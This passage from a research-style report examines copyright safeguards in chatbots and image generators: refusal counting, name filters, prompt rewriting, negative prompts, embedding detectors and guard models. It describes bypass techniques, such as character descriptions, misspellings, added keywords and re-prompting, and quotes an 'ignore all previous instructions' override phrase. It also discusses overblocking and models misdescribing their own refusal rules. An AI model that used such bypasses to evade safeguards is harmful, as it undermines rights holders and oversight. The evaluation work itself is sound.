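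Hui and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of copyright terms may have made the commercial models more cautious. That would be a reaction to surface wording, though useful in this case. But the models may instead have detected that the user wanted to ignore the law. Both explanations predict the same result, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

The researchers also read 100 runs in which the agent ended up using a restricted picture. In about 45, the agent never opened the file with the notice. In about 25, it opened the file and used the picture anyway, sometimes assuming that the user had already obtained the rights.

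### Is it infringement to repeat the user's own text?

Both studies of pasted passages, by Xu, Li and colleagues and by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, treat a model's compliance as possible copyright infringement. They use the same rule, that repeating or translating protected text infringes copyright and summarising it does not. Xu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not attempt a strict legal analysis, and neither study shows that a court would agree.

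The rule has some merit. An answer that repeats a passage is a new copy, and copyright owners generally control translations as well as copies. The text also may not have come from the user, since many systems search the web and add what they find to the prompt. An answer that repeats a news article could then give users something they had never paid for or even opened.

The rule is much less convincing when the user pasted the passage. One of the test instructions asks for the third sentence of a paragraph, which the user could find by looking. Cooper separates memorization from market substitution, which is whether a copy could replace a purchase of the original. Someone who already has a passage is unlikely to buy it because a chatbot refused to repeat it. In the United States, the lack of market harm would favour fair use, though a court would also weigh the other three factors. The same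 translation prompt could come from a reader who wants to understand a foreign news article or a publisher who wants to sell an unauthorised translation.

GPT-4o's refusal of 95 percent of translation requests may therefore include a lot of overblocking. The studies also cannot show what a model has memorized. Cooper gives the example of a chatbot that repeats the first line of *Harry Potter* because the user typed the line and asked the chatbot to repeat it.

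### How researchers count refusals

Liu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it matched a list of stock phrases, such as "I apologize", "I cannot provide" and "I must decline". This is a keyword filter for answers, and it has the same weaknesses as one for prompts. The list includes "I do not have the information", so the filter could count a model that didn't know a song as refusing to print it. The list also includes "Here is a summary of", which might introduce a helpful answer.

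In the experiment by Xu, Li and colleagues, one model neither refused nor copied when told to repeat a passage. It replied that the passage seemed to come from Rebecca Stead's novel *When You Reach Me* and asked if that was right. In another case, a model declined to repeat a text that might be under copyright and offered to write an "original story" instead, but the story scored above 0.8 for overlap with the passage. The researchers call this a "false violation" because the model was not trying to repeat the text, but a score that high means most of the words were the same. A phrase list that included "I cannot repeat" would have counted this answer as a successful refusal.

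Both studies of copyright notices used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer was a refusal. People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4 in 98 percent of 200 cases in the 2024 study and 99 percent of 300 cases in the 2025 study. High agreement was easier to reach because refusals were rare. The 24 refusal rates in the 2024 study, one for each model and task, average about 7 percent. In a sample with that mix, a judge that never recorded a refusal would still be right about 93 percent of the time. The share of actual refusals that GPT-4 identified would be a more useful measure.

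*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) combines the two methods. Mittal first checked answers to harmful requests for 48 refusal phrases. If an answer contained one but also had substantial content, a second model read it along with the prompt. This can catch an answer that opens with an apology and then supplies what the user wanted.

The model used as a judge may have its own safeguards. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 100 prompts and answers that people had already labelled. Anthropic's service returned no usable label for five of them, which the researchers attribute to its content controls. People had marked four of those five as non-compliance. The test was not about copyright, but a copyright filter on the judge could similarly prevent it from labelling answers that contain protected text.

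### What refusals reveal about the safeguard

A keyword filter would produce the drop in refusals in *SHIELD*, but other safeguards could too. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 95 percent of direct requests for lyrics and only 18 percent of those for books. A filter that looked for the word "lyrics" would explain this, since only the requests for songs used that word. So would a list of titles that were mostly songs. OpenAI might equally have trained the model to decline requests for lyrics, without using a list. An output filter that recognised lyrics is less likely, because the model copied as many as 45 consecutive words of one song when given only the opening.

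A researcher could narrow down what triggers a refusal by asking for the lyrics of a song that doesn't exist. A refusal would suggest that the safeguard reacts to the word "lyrics" rather than to a list of real titles. But the result would not show whether a filter or the model's training caused the refusal, because a trained refusal can also depend on a single word, as the experiments with "shoot" and "money" showed.

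Researchers can examine the internals of an open-weight model. When they turned down one internal feature of GPT-OSS-20B, its copyright refusals became weaker, so at least those refusals came from the model and not from an external word list. Commercial systems rarely allow such a test, although Gemini's empty answers, which included a link to the documentation, made it possible to identify a specific safeguard. Liu and colleagues sometimes saw a provider's safety filter block an answer and counted these blocks as refusals, so their published rates combine the filter's blocks with the model's own refusals.

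Asking a model how it decides which requests to refuse is also unreliable. Mittal had four models describe their rules for 45 categories of harmful request, then tested whether they followed them. Llama 3.3 70B's stated rules required it to refuse every request in 36 of the categories, but its behaviour matched its rules only about a quarter of the time. The reasoning model o4-mini followed its stated rules 80 percent of the time, but for 13 categories it gave no description clear enough to test. The categories covered harm in general, but there is little reason to expect a chatbot's explanations of its copyright refusals to be any more accurate.

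## Named and described characters in image generation

Image generators allow a cleaner comparison than *SHIELD* did, because a user can keep the same instruction and replace only the character's name with a description. For example, the user can ask for a picture of Super Mario or of a plump, moustached plumber in a red cap and blue overalls.

Image generators are relevant to language models because a language model often handles the prompt before the image model receives it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes policy checks by a language model before generation, followed by a monitor trained to reason about the prompt's intent. The monitor examines the text and any uploaded images, then the finished picture. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for the next version, ChatGPT Images 2.6. The 2.5 card gives test results for violence, hate and several other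 categories, but not for copyright, so the detailed evidence on characters comes from outside researchers and older systems.

A person or a vision-language model has to judge whether a generated image shows a recognisable character, because the same character can appear in any pose or setting and researchers can't count copied words as they can in text. Generating a recognisable character does not always infringe copyright, but a Chinese court has held an image service liable for generating the superhero Ultraman.

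### Fifty characters, with and without their names

In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) requested images of 50 popular characters, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. Their main tests used Playground v2.5, an open model, with no filter. About 60 percent of the characters appeared when the prompt gave the name, and about 48 percent when it gave a 60-word description without the name. A filter that blocked every name would therefore still have let users generate nearly half of the characters from descriptions.

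The gap between 60 and 48 percent is only six characters, and the measurement was too imprecise to give it much weight. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, judged whether each picture showed a copyrighted character. It agreed with the majority of six human judges on 82.5 percent of 200 sampled pictures. The choice of description also mattered. He and colleagues wrote 100 descriptions of each character with GPT-4 and used the image model's text encoder to rank them by how close their meaning was to the character's name. The closest descriptions produced 24 of the 50 characters, and the most distant produced 16.

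Even a prompt as short as "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. To find such words for other characters, He and colleagues counted which words appeared most often with each character's name in the captions of LAION, a large public collection of images used to train image generators. Prompts with five of these words produced almost as many characters as 60-word descriptions, and prompts with twenty produced more. This is probably because the model had learned from captions to associate ordinary words with one famous character.

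Misspelling a character's name can get past a keyword filter, but it seldom led Playground to produce the character. With one random letter replaced in each name, the model produced only 8 of the 50 characters, and with three letters replaced it produced one. Misspellings might work better on a system that first passes the prompt to a language model, because the language model could correct the spelling.

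Luxi He and colleagues also tested DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator at the time. It blocked prompts that named the characters but drew some of the characters from 60-word descriptions. They published examples of these images but did not report a success rate.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how often descriptions of six characters produced recognisable pictures of them. Five people judged the pictures. On average, DALL·E 3 produced a recognisable character from 56 percent of descriptions through ChatGPT and 73 percent through Microsoft Designer. Midjourney, a competing service, did so for 93 percent. The rates differed widely between characters. Through ChatGPT, the rate was 83 percent for Spider-Man and 35 percent for Super Mario. The figures are rough because there were only 20 pictures per character.

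Wang and colleagues also got different results from He and colleagues with prompts that named the character. These prompts succeeded at least 83 percent of the time for each of the six characters through OpenAI's API, and every time through Microsoft Designer. Either the block on names did not cover every service that used DALL·E 3, or OpenAI changed it between the two studies.

### Rewriting the prompt instead of refusing it

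A provider can also rewrite the request and still return a picture. In ChatGPT, a language model rewrote each prompt before DALL·E 3 received it, following instructions that included rules on copyright. Luxi He and colleagues imitated this step with GPT-4, using a version of those instructions that others had extracted from ChatGPT. GPT-4 had to replace any copyrighted character with a different one, changing features such as colour or hairstyle. This reduced the number of characters detected in Playground's pictures from about 30 to 14.

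Prompt rewriting can fail by turning a direct request for a character into an indirect one. Given the prompt "Mario", GPT-4 removed the name but asked for a middle-aged man of Italian descent from the world of classic video games, with a bushy moustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls. The rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained, on average, more of the words associated with it in LAION's captions.

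Negative prompts, which list things that the image model should avoid, made a further difference. Playground begins with random noise and removes some of it at each of 50 steps. At each step it makes two predictions of the noise to remove, one guided by the prompt and one by the negative prompt, and combines them:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{neg}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{neg}})$$

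Here $w$ is the guidance strength, which He and colleagues set to 3. If the prediction for one point in the picture is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.2 with the negative prompt, the combined value is 0.2 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.1. This is further from the negative prompt's value than the prompt alone would give. Over many steps, this pushes the picture away from the unwanted character.

The table shows the average number of characters detected, out of 50.

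| Negative prompt | Prompt is the character's name | Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten associated keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

The phrase "copyrighted character" did not work as a negative prompt, because the image model could avoid Mario by name but could not identify which characters were under copyright. The safeguard therefore has to identify the character first, which is easy if the user gives a name and harder if the user gives a description. He et al. supplied the correct name themselves, although they also tested two detectors that might identify the character. With the name as a negative prompt, descriptions produced about 10 characters instead of 21.

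Combining rewriting with negative prompts also worked on three other open image models, reducing the number of characters detected from 25–34 to 2–5. It was less effective on VideoFusion, a video generator, where the number fell from 28 to 11.

He and colleagues checked whether the pictures still matched what users wanted. A second model estimated the probability that each picture showed the character's general type, such as "a cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. The average rose from 0.75 with no safeguard to 0.81 with both. But this measure treats any cartoon mouse as satisfying a request for Mickey Mouse, so it is a better guide to how well the method serves users who only wanted a mouse.

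A later method improved on prompt rewriting for the same characters. *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (2024) proposes generating several pictures from rewritten prompts and keeping the most generic, so most of the extra computing goes into pictures that are discarded.

### Fourteen image generators in March 2026

Researchers at Sony AI ran a much larger comparison in March 2026 and published it that July. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* covers 14 image generators and 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. Each subject has nine prompts, for a total of 1,809. One gives the name, two give the name and a description of about 60 words, and the other six omit the name and use two short descriptions, two long descriptions and two lists of keywords.

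The prompts with both a name and a description are especially useful because the researchers could remove the name and keep the description. The comparison is imperfect, though, because removing the name also removed a label, such as "comic superhero/villain - DC Comics".

Leaving out the name lowered the refusal rate, but adding a description to the name did not. Amazon's Titan Image G2 and Nova Canvas and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused about 80 percent of the named prompts, two to five times their rates for unnamed ones. They refused nearly every prompt that named a character or celebrity, and most of the named prompts they accepted were for logos.

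On average, the 14 systems refused 7 to 8 percent of unnamed prompts. The overall averages imply that they refused about 20 percent of named ones. About 50 percent of named prompts produced a picture with a recognisable character, celebrity or logo, compared with 27 to 28 percent of unnamed prompts.

The systems' safeguards are very different, which the averages don't show. The table shows nine of the systems. Its last two columns cover only superheroes and villains, requested through a description of about 60 words.

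| System | Refused, all prompts | Recognisable, all prompts | Refused, described superheroes | Recognisable, described superheroes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% | 66% | 17% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% | 40% | 14% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% | 18% | 43% |
| GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% | 37% | 29% |
| DALL·E 3 | 11% | 18% | 22% | 39% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% | 45% | 12% | 52% |
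| Google Imagen 3 | 6% | 44% | 8% | 58% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1% | 41% | 0% | 56% |
| Flux.1-dev (open weights) | 0% | 34% | 0% | 59% |

Gen-4 Image refused nearly every prompt that named a superhero. When prompts described the superhero instead, it refused only 18 percent of them, and 43 percent produced a recognisable character. This pattern is consistent with a filter that blocks a list of names.

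Titan Image G2 must have used more than a list of names, since it refused 66 percent of the superhero descriptions. Across all categories, it refused 29 percent of the short descriptions and 42 percent of the long ones, which suggests that it responded to the amount of identifying detail. It may have detected the character in the prompt, or it may have generated a picture and then detected the character there. Both would return the same error code, so the researchers could not tell which had happened.

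DALL·E 3 produced recognisable material far less often than Nano Banana but refused no more prompts, so comparing refusal rates alone would not have revealed the difference. OpenAI's documentation for DALL·E 3 lists five safety measures and connects only one, prompt rewriting, with intellectual property. Rewriting may explain why DALL·E 3 returned so many pictures without a recognisable character.

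The type of subject also made a large difference, as these averages for the 60-word descriptions show.

| Subject | Refused | Recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Superheroes and villains | 15% | 48% |
| Other comic, cartoon and manga characters | 9% | 27% |
| Video game characters | 8% | 28% |
| Company logos | 2% | 31% |
| Celebrities | 6% | 8% |

Only the first three rows are mainly about copyright. Trademark law protects logos, and the right of publicity protects a celebrity's likeness, so a provider may have separate policies for them. The three systems with the highest refusal rates accepted nearly all the logo prompts, but DALL·E 3 refused logos more often than anything else. The low occurrence rate for celebrities may be due to vague descriptions. One prompt for Daniel Craig described a tall, lean actor with short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw, which fits many people.

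The refusal rates are more reliable than the occurrence rates. They come from the error codes the systems returned, although the same code can also cover violent or sexual content. The occurrence rates come from a vision-language model that was right about 68 percent of the time in the study's tests and tended to find protected material where there was none, so the true rates are probably lower. The model also counted any recognisable character, even if it was not the one the prompt described.

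A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the prompts that left out characters' names, and this may have raised the refusal rates. The researchers point out that some safeguards use language models, which might detect model-written text more easily than an ordinary user's description. Some prompts also contained strong clues, such as the keywords "golden lasso" and "amazonian armor" for Wonder Woman. But Llama also made mistakes, and one description gave her golden hair instead of black. In the published sample, 56 attempts to generate her, some with her name and some without, resulted in 15 refusals, 40 recognisable pictures and one picture that the detector classified as safe.

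Sony also has a commercial interest in the results. It shares the rights to Spider-Man with Marvel, and evidence that other companies' safeguards can be bypassed could help it in negotiations or in court. Several of the researchers on the study by Wang and colleagues worked at Sony AI too. A study by He and colleagues, which lists no affiliation with Sony, also found that descriptions could get past a block on names, so that finding does not depend on Sony's research.

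The Sony AI tests used Google's models through its developer service, and the Gemini app may have had different safeguards. In February 2026, after Disney had sent Google a legal demand, Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* reported that Gemini refused both "explicit and subtle" requests for Disney characters but still drew Shrek, who belongs to another studio. Haughton, in *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise*, generated some Disney images without difficulty. Both tests were informal. If Gemini did block subtle requests for Disney characters and allow Shrek, its safeguard could connect a description with the character's owner as well as the character.

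### When the user has never heard of the character

A low refusal rate for descriptions seems like a failure if users are trying to get around a filter, but much more reasonable if they don't know the character exists. Someone designing a game might ask for a video game plumber without thinking of Mario. This is not a copyright-seeking request, so flagging it with an input filter would be a false positive, even though the picture might infringe copyright.

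The Sony AI researchers distinguish between inadvertent and adversarial users, but they present their prompts without character names sometimes as everyday use by people who don't intend to generate protected material and sometimes as simulated attempts to bypass safeguards. Titan's 66 percent refusal rate for described superheroes could therefore reflect good detection or severe overblocking, depending on who sends such prompts.

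The descriptions in all three studies are closer to what the deliberate user would write. Language models wrote them after receiving the character's name, so they combine details that someone who had never heard of the character would be unlikely to put together. For example, one prompt from Wang and colleagues, which few people would write without thinking of Spider-Man, asks for a superhero in a tight red and blue suit with a web pattern and large white eyes, crouching on a skyscraper.

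Shorter prompts are more convincing examples of inadvertent requests. Warner Bros. Discovery's complaint in *WBE v. Midjourney*, filed in September 2025, alleges that the prompt "classic comic book superhero battle" produced pictures of Superman, Batman and the Flash. According to the complaint, Midjourney could have left the studio's works out of training, rejected prompts that request its characters, and screened the pictures. Rejecting prompts would not help much here, because a filter strict enough to block this one would also block requests for new superheroes.

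People who infringe by accident may be the least able to protect themselves. Someone who describes Batman to get a picture of him will recognise the result, but a game designer may publish a picture of Mario without realising it. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) considers a legal rule that would make users, not the service, liable for what they generate. It warns that this could be unfair to people whose pictures infringe "through no choice or fault of their own", and suggests that providers could cover these users' legal costs and damages.

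Negative prompts avoid some of the difficulty because the system does not have to guess the user's intent. If it recognises that a description matches Mario, it can add his name to the negative prompt and draw a different plumber. The game designer gets a usable picture, and someone trying to get around the filter does not get Mario. The method would fail an illustrator working for Nintendo, who could send the same description and have the right to use the character.

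## How semantic detection works

An image service must recognise that a request for a moustached plumber in a red cap describes Mario before it can add his name to a negative prompt. Some semantic detectors compare the prompt with stored examples, others query a general language model about it, and others use a guard model trained on labelled prompts.

### Comparing the prompt with stored descriptions

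An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Training adjusts the model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "A stout tradesman who fixes pipes and wears a scarlet hat" shares hardly any words with "a plump plumber in a red cap", but their embeddings should be close. *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, by Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, compares five embedding models for a filter on a Japanese chatbot. It gives sizes for four of them, which produce 768 or 1,024 numbers for each text.

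To build a detector, an operator embeds descriptions of protected characters, or examples of copyright-seeking requests, and stores the results. The detector then embeds each new prompt and compares it with the stored embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here $a \cdot b$ means multiplying the numbers in matching positions of $a$ and $b$ and adding the results. $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A similarity of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

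In an invented example with only two numbers per embedding, the prompt's embedding is (3, 4), that of the stored description of Mario is (4, 3) and that of the stored description of Elsa is (5, 0). All three embeddings have length 5. The prompt's similarity to Mario is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96, and its similarity to Elsa is (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / 25 = 0.6. A detector with a threshold of 0.7 would flag the prompt as a description of Mario.

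He et al. built a detector of this kind with a small OpenAI embedding model and a threshold of 0.7. A match also identifies the character, so the service can add that character's name to the negative prompt. The operator can protect a new character by storing another description, without retraining.

The stored examples have to resemble the request, though. A description of "Eye of the Tiger" might catch the Rocky III prompt, but it would probably miss a prompt containing the song's opening line and a request for more, because a line of lyrics seldom resembles a description of its song. To catch that prompt, the operator would also have to store embeddings of the lyrics.

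Similarity can also help predict what an image model will draw. He et al. had GPT-4 rewrite prompts for each of their 50 characters 100 times, instructing it to avoid the character, and ranked the rewrites by how close they were to the character's name. The closest rewrites still produced 20 of the 50 characters, and the most distant produced 12. A service could use such a score to reject a poor rewrite before generating an image, but even the most distant rewrites often produced the character.

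### Choosing a threshold

He et al. report results for only one threshold, so the scores below are invented to show the effect of changing it. Five requests for lyrics have similarities of 0.91, 0.84, 0.76, 0.66 and 0.52 to the nearest stored example. Five lawful prompts score 0.79, 0.68, 0.45, 0.31 and 0.12.

| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 40% |
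| 0.6 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes every false positive but lets three of the five requests through. No threshold separates the requests from the lawful prompts, because the lawful prompt at 0.79 scores higher than three of the requests. That prompt might be the question about who owns a song's lyrics. An embedding summarises the whole text, so two prompts about the same lyrics can have similar embeddings even if only one is a request for the words.

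A threshold that works well for one embedding model may not suit another. Rzepka and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each model, taking the value that classified the most training prompts correctly. Their training prompts were split evenly between the two groups, so this method treats the two kinds of error as equally important. That would be a poor choice for a copyright filter on ordinary traffic, where lawful prompts far outnumber the others.

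### Asking a language model

A language model can judge a prompt without any stored examples. He and colleagues gave a model each description and asked, "Does the following description resemble any copyrighted character?" Because this question tests for resemblance rather than intent, the model would flag a game designer's description that happened to resemble Mario, even if the designer had never heard of him. For lyrics, an operator could instead ask whether the user is trying to obtain the words of an existing song. That question distinguishes the Rocky III prompt from a student's request for an explanation of the same song.

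Operators can also supply a written policy. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) includes one on intellectual property. Under this policy, the model should refuse requests for "direct copies of copyrighted text beyond a fair-use excerpt" and requests that encourage infringement. It should offer a summary or point to public resources where possible, and give references that help the user find the original lawfully.

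Their template combines a user's prompt with the policies and names the category that the model should consider most closely. The model must cite the relevant parts of the policy in its reasoning, then refuse, comply or "safe-complete" (give a limited answer that stays within the rules). Under this policy, the model should refuse the Rocky III prompt and summarize the song instead. If the model wrongly treats the student's question as a request for lyrics, the summary still gives the student most of what they wanted.

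The policy leaves the hardest decisions to the model. It sets no length limit for a fair-use excerpt, and the Supreme Court once found that 300 words was too long. It also gives no method for checking whether a work is still under copyright.

Pathmanathan and Huang used the policies to create training data rather than to filter requests to a public service. A strong reasoning model received each prompt with the policies and wrote out its reasoning and an answer. The researchers then removed the policies and trained smaller models on the rest. OpenAI developed this method, called deliberative alignment, partly because a model that has to read every policy with every prompt is slow and can miss the relevant instruction. The trained models can refuse requests without the policy text, but an operator who wants to change the rules has to train them again.

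Pathmanathan and Huang took their training prompts from the data behind *STAR-1* (2025), a safety dataset for reasoning models. *STAR-1* used GPT-4o to sort harmful requests into eight categories, with unclear ones under "Other", and excluded that group to keep only requests that nearly everyone would consider harmful. Excluding unclear cases is sensible for requests to threaten a witness but less suitable for copyright, where many cases depend on the country, the age of the work and the amount copied. Only 3.4 percent of Pathmanathan and Huang's training data concerned intellectual property.

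The trained models were also inconsistent. The researchers generated eight answers to each harmful prompt, with some randomness in word choice. Many prompts that had led to an unsafe answer on one attempt led to safe answers on more than half of the eight. The tests covered harm in general, but a copyright safeguard with the same inconsistency would sometimes fail when a user repeated a request, as the publishers suing Anthropic allege happens with "re-prompting". A keyword filter doesn't have this problem, and a separate detector can avoid most of it by always choosing the most likely label instead of sampling one.

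Language models can also misjudge subtle cases. In the joint test by government institutes, Vij and colleagues had a language model decide whether answers were acceptable and compared its decisions with those of human annotators. They considered it a promising baseline but concluded that people still had to check its decisions, especially on mixed answers, such as a warning followed by part of what the user had asked for.

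### Guard models and their categories

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model trained from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The model receives a list of eleven categories and the user's message. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the message is unsafe, the category on the second. It can label answers in the same way.

The intellectual property category consists of plagiarism, copyright infringement and "style mimicking". Copying a passage from *Frankenstein* without naming Mary Shelley can be plagiarism, but it doesn't infringe copyright. Copyright generally doesn't protect a style either, so a copyright filter would be overblocking if it blocked a request for a new poem in the style of a living poet.

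BingoGuard also rates how severe an answer is. For intellectual property, the levels are roughly these:

| Level | What the answer contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | Educational discussion of infringement and its consequences |
| 2 | General information about ways to infringe, without usable instructions |
| 3 | Detailed steps for infringing, or advice on avoiding enforcement |
| 4 | Protected text itself, such as lyrics or paragraphs of a book without a citation, or praise for infringement |

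Levels 3 and 4 correspond to very different requests, such as asking how to remove a watermark from a copyrighted image and asking for the lyrics of a song. The first is a request for advice on infringing. Only the second is a copyright-seeking request, because the user wants the protected text itself, and may not think of this as infringement. BingoGuard gives both prompts the same label because its severity levels apply only to answers. An operator who wanted to answer questions about watermarks but refuse requests for lyrics would need finer categories.

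Level 4's reference to citations is also a poor guide to copyright. Adding the songwriter's name to a full set of lyrics may prevent plagiarism, but the answer still copies the song.

Intellectual property accounts for only 28 of the 16,722 labelled answers in the training data and, judging from the totals, about 122 of the 18,109 unsafe prompts. The test set has 988 answers, 38 of them in this category. Across all categories, BingoGuard flagged 97 percent of the level 4 answers and 75 percent of those at level 2, but Yin and colleagues report no separate result for intellectual property. With so few training examples, the model could easily do worse in this category than it does on average.

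Changing the threshold would not solve the problem of mixed categories. A guard model assigns a probability to the word "unsafe", and an operator could block only above, say, 0.95. Yin and colleagues found that this probability is only weakly related to severity. For unsafe answers, both BingoGuard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 gave an average probability above 0.9 at every severity level. This probability mostly reflects how confident the model is that something is wrong.

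Guard models, like models trained to refuse, can learn to react to individual words. To counter this, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless prompts containing words such as "kill", including a sentence about a programmer who killed a hanging process, and added them to the training data as safe examples. A developer could adapt this method to copyright by adding lawful prompts that contain "lyrics" or "full text".

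In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) describe a much smaller guard model, with 0.3 billion parameters. One of its 14 harm categories is "Copyright Violation", which covers the unauthorised reproduction or generation of copyrighted material. This definition fits requests for copyrighted material much more closely than BingoGuard's category does.

GLiGuard's training labels may miss some requests for copyrighted material. The training data already had labels for safe and unsafe text, and GPT-4.1 chose a category only for the unsafe text. The rest automatically became "benign". If the original annotators had labelled a request for song lyrics safe, GLiGuard learned that such requests are harmless. Neither Zaratiana and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues report a separate score for copyright.

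The rule for combining a classifier's labels can trade missed harmful prompts for false positives. GLiGuard gives each prompt a safety label, a harm category and a label for any jailbreak technique. The researchers first used only the safety label, then marked a prompt unsafe if any of the three indicated a problem. On a benchmark of plainly harmful prompts, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 93.4 to 98.7. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, it lowered the score from 73.0 to 66.9, which they attribute to false positives on borderline prompts. Requests involving copyrighted works include many borderline cases, so the stricter rule could wrongly flag many legitimate requests.

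### A test with 400 prompts

He et al. tested their embedding detector and their language model on the same 200 descriptions of copyrighted characters and 200 ordinary image prompts unlikely to raise copyright issues.

| Detector | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 93.68% | 3.32% | 95.14% |
| Embedding comparison | 91.26% | 4.36% | 93.28% |

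If these descriptions left out the characters' names, as those in the main experiments did, a filter with a list of names would have caught few or none of them. Both semantic detectors caught more than nine in ten. This is good evidence that software can recognise a famous character from a description, and He and colleagues reasonably conclude that building such a detector is feasible.

The results don't show that either design is better. The two differ by about five true positives out of 200 descriptions and about two false positives on ordinary prompts, and another sample could reverse either difference.

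The ordinary prompts also made the test fairly easy. The researchers chose them to be free of copyright issues, so the set probably had few prompts that resemble a protected character without copying it, such as a plumber repairing a sink or a new superhero in a red cape. A detector that flagged every cartoonish figure might do well on this test and still block much original work. The test could also overstate how often a detector would wrongly flag prompts to a chatbot, because many of those are about computer code or travel plans, which a detector would probably flag less often than image prompts.

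### How many flags would be right

Half the prompts in the test described a copyrighted character. In actual use the share would be much lower. If $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are copyright-seeking, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, then the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose 1 percent of 100,000 prompts are copyright-seeking. The language model would catch about 937 of these 1,000 prompts. It would also flag about 3,287 of the other 99,000, so only about 22 percent of its flags would be correct. For the embedding detector, about 17 percent would be correct. The next table repeats the calculation for the language model with other shares of copyright-seeking prompts.

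| Copyright-seeking share | Requests caught | Other prompts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94 | 3,317 | 3% |
| 1% | 937 | 3,287 | 22% |
| 10% | 9,368 | 2,988 | 76% |
| 50% | 46,840 | 1,660 | 97% |

The 1 percent figure is an assumption, since providers seldom publish how many of their users ask for protected text. The false-positive rate comes from only 200 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 7 percent. At 2 percent, about a third of the flags would be correct, and at 7 percent, about an eighth.

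If 1 percent of prompts seek copyrighted material, the language model would need a false-positive rate below about 0.95 percent for at least half of its flags to be correct. A provider could lower the rate by raising the threshold for flagging a prompt, but the model would then miss more of these requests. The provider could also respond to flags with something milder than a refusal, such as a negative prompt.

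### Alarming words

Semantic detectors can still react to individual words. Zaratiana and colleagues reviewed a sample of GLiGuard's mistakes and found several harmless prompts flagged because of one alarming word or phrase. GLiGuard labelled "Like a gun?" as violence, "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation, and a question about charging people for a newsletter as non-violent crime. The researchers also found false alarms in prompts that opened with "ignore all previous instructions" and then asked for ordinary marketing help.

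These are much the same errors a keyword filter makes. They are less frequent but harder to correct, because the operator has no word list from which to delete "charge".

Two of the published examples concern copyright. GLiGuard wrongly passed as safe a question about how people pirate songs and whether torrents are risky, though the user wanted advice on infringing rather than the text or recording of a song. It also passed a question about how to use copyrighted material ethically in a creative writing assignment, which the benchmark counted as an error because the question was labeled "unsafe". Zaratiana and colleagues consider that label debatable, and it is hard to see what harm an answer could do. The annotators may themselves have reacted to the word "copyrighted". A guard model trained on such labels, or tuned to match them, would overblock.

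GLiGuard made the opposite mistake with long stories. It missed several harmful requests inside elaborate fictional settings, apparently because the large amount of harmless text around them made them harder to detect.

### Added keywords and other languages

Unlike a copyright detector, which blocks certain requests, the filter that Rzepka and colleagues tested allows only one topic. It restricts their chatbot to questions about Japanese export controls so that strangers can't use an expensive model for free. The researchers averaged the embeddings of 86 genuine questions to get a centroid, the central point of the permitted topic. The filter refuses any prompt whose similarity to the centroid is too low.

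They tried to fool it by putting one to five random export-control terms in front of each of 336 unrelated prompts. They ran the same test on a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between permitted and forbidden examples. The table shows the share of these prompts that each filter refused.

| Embedding model | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms | Classifier, 1 term | Classifier, 5 terms |
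|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual Gemma 2 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 51% |
| Japanese BERT | 71% | 58% | 96% | 64% |
| BGE-M3 | 71% | 29% | 97% | 70% |
| Sentence-BERT | 78% | 20% | 89% | 57% |
| Multilingual E5 | 55% | 9% | 98% | 68% |

With four of the five embedding models, the classifier withstood five added terms better than the centroid did. The centroid was more robust with Gemma 2, and Rzepka and colleagues conclude that it is the more robust method. The choice of embedding model mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

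Even Gemma 2's near-perfect result calls for some caution. The researchers measured only how often the filters refused unrelated prompts, not how often they refused genuine questions about export controls, and a filter that refused everything would also score 100 percent.

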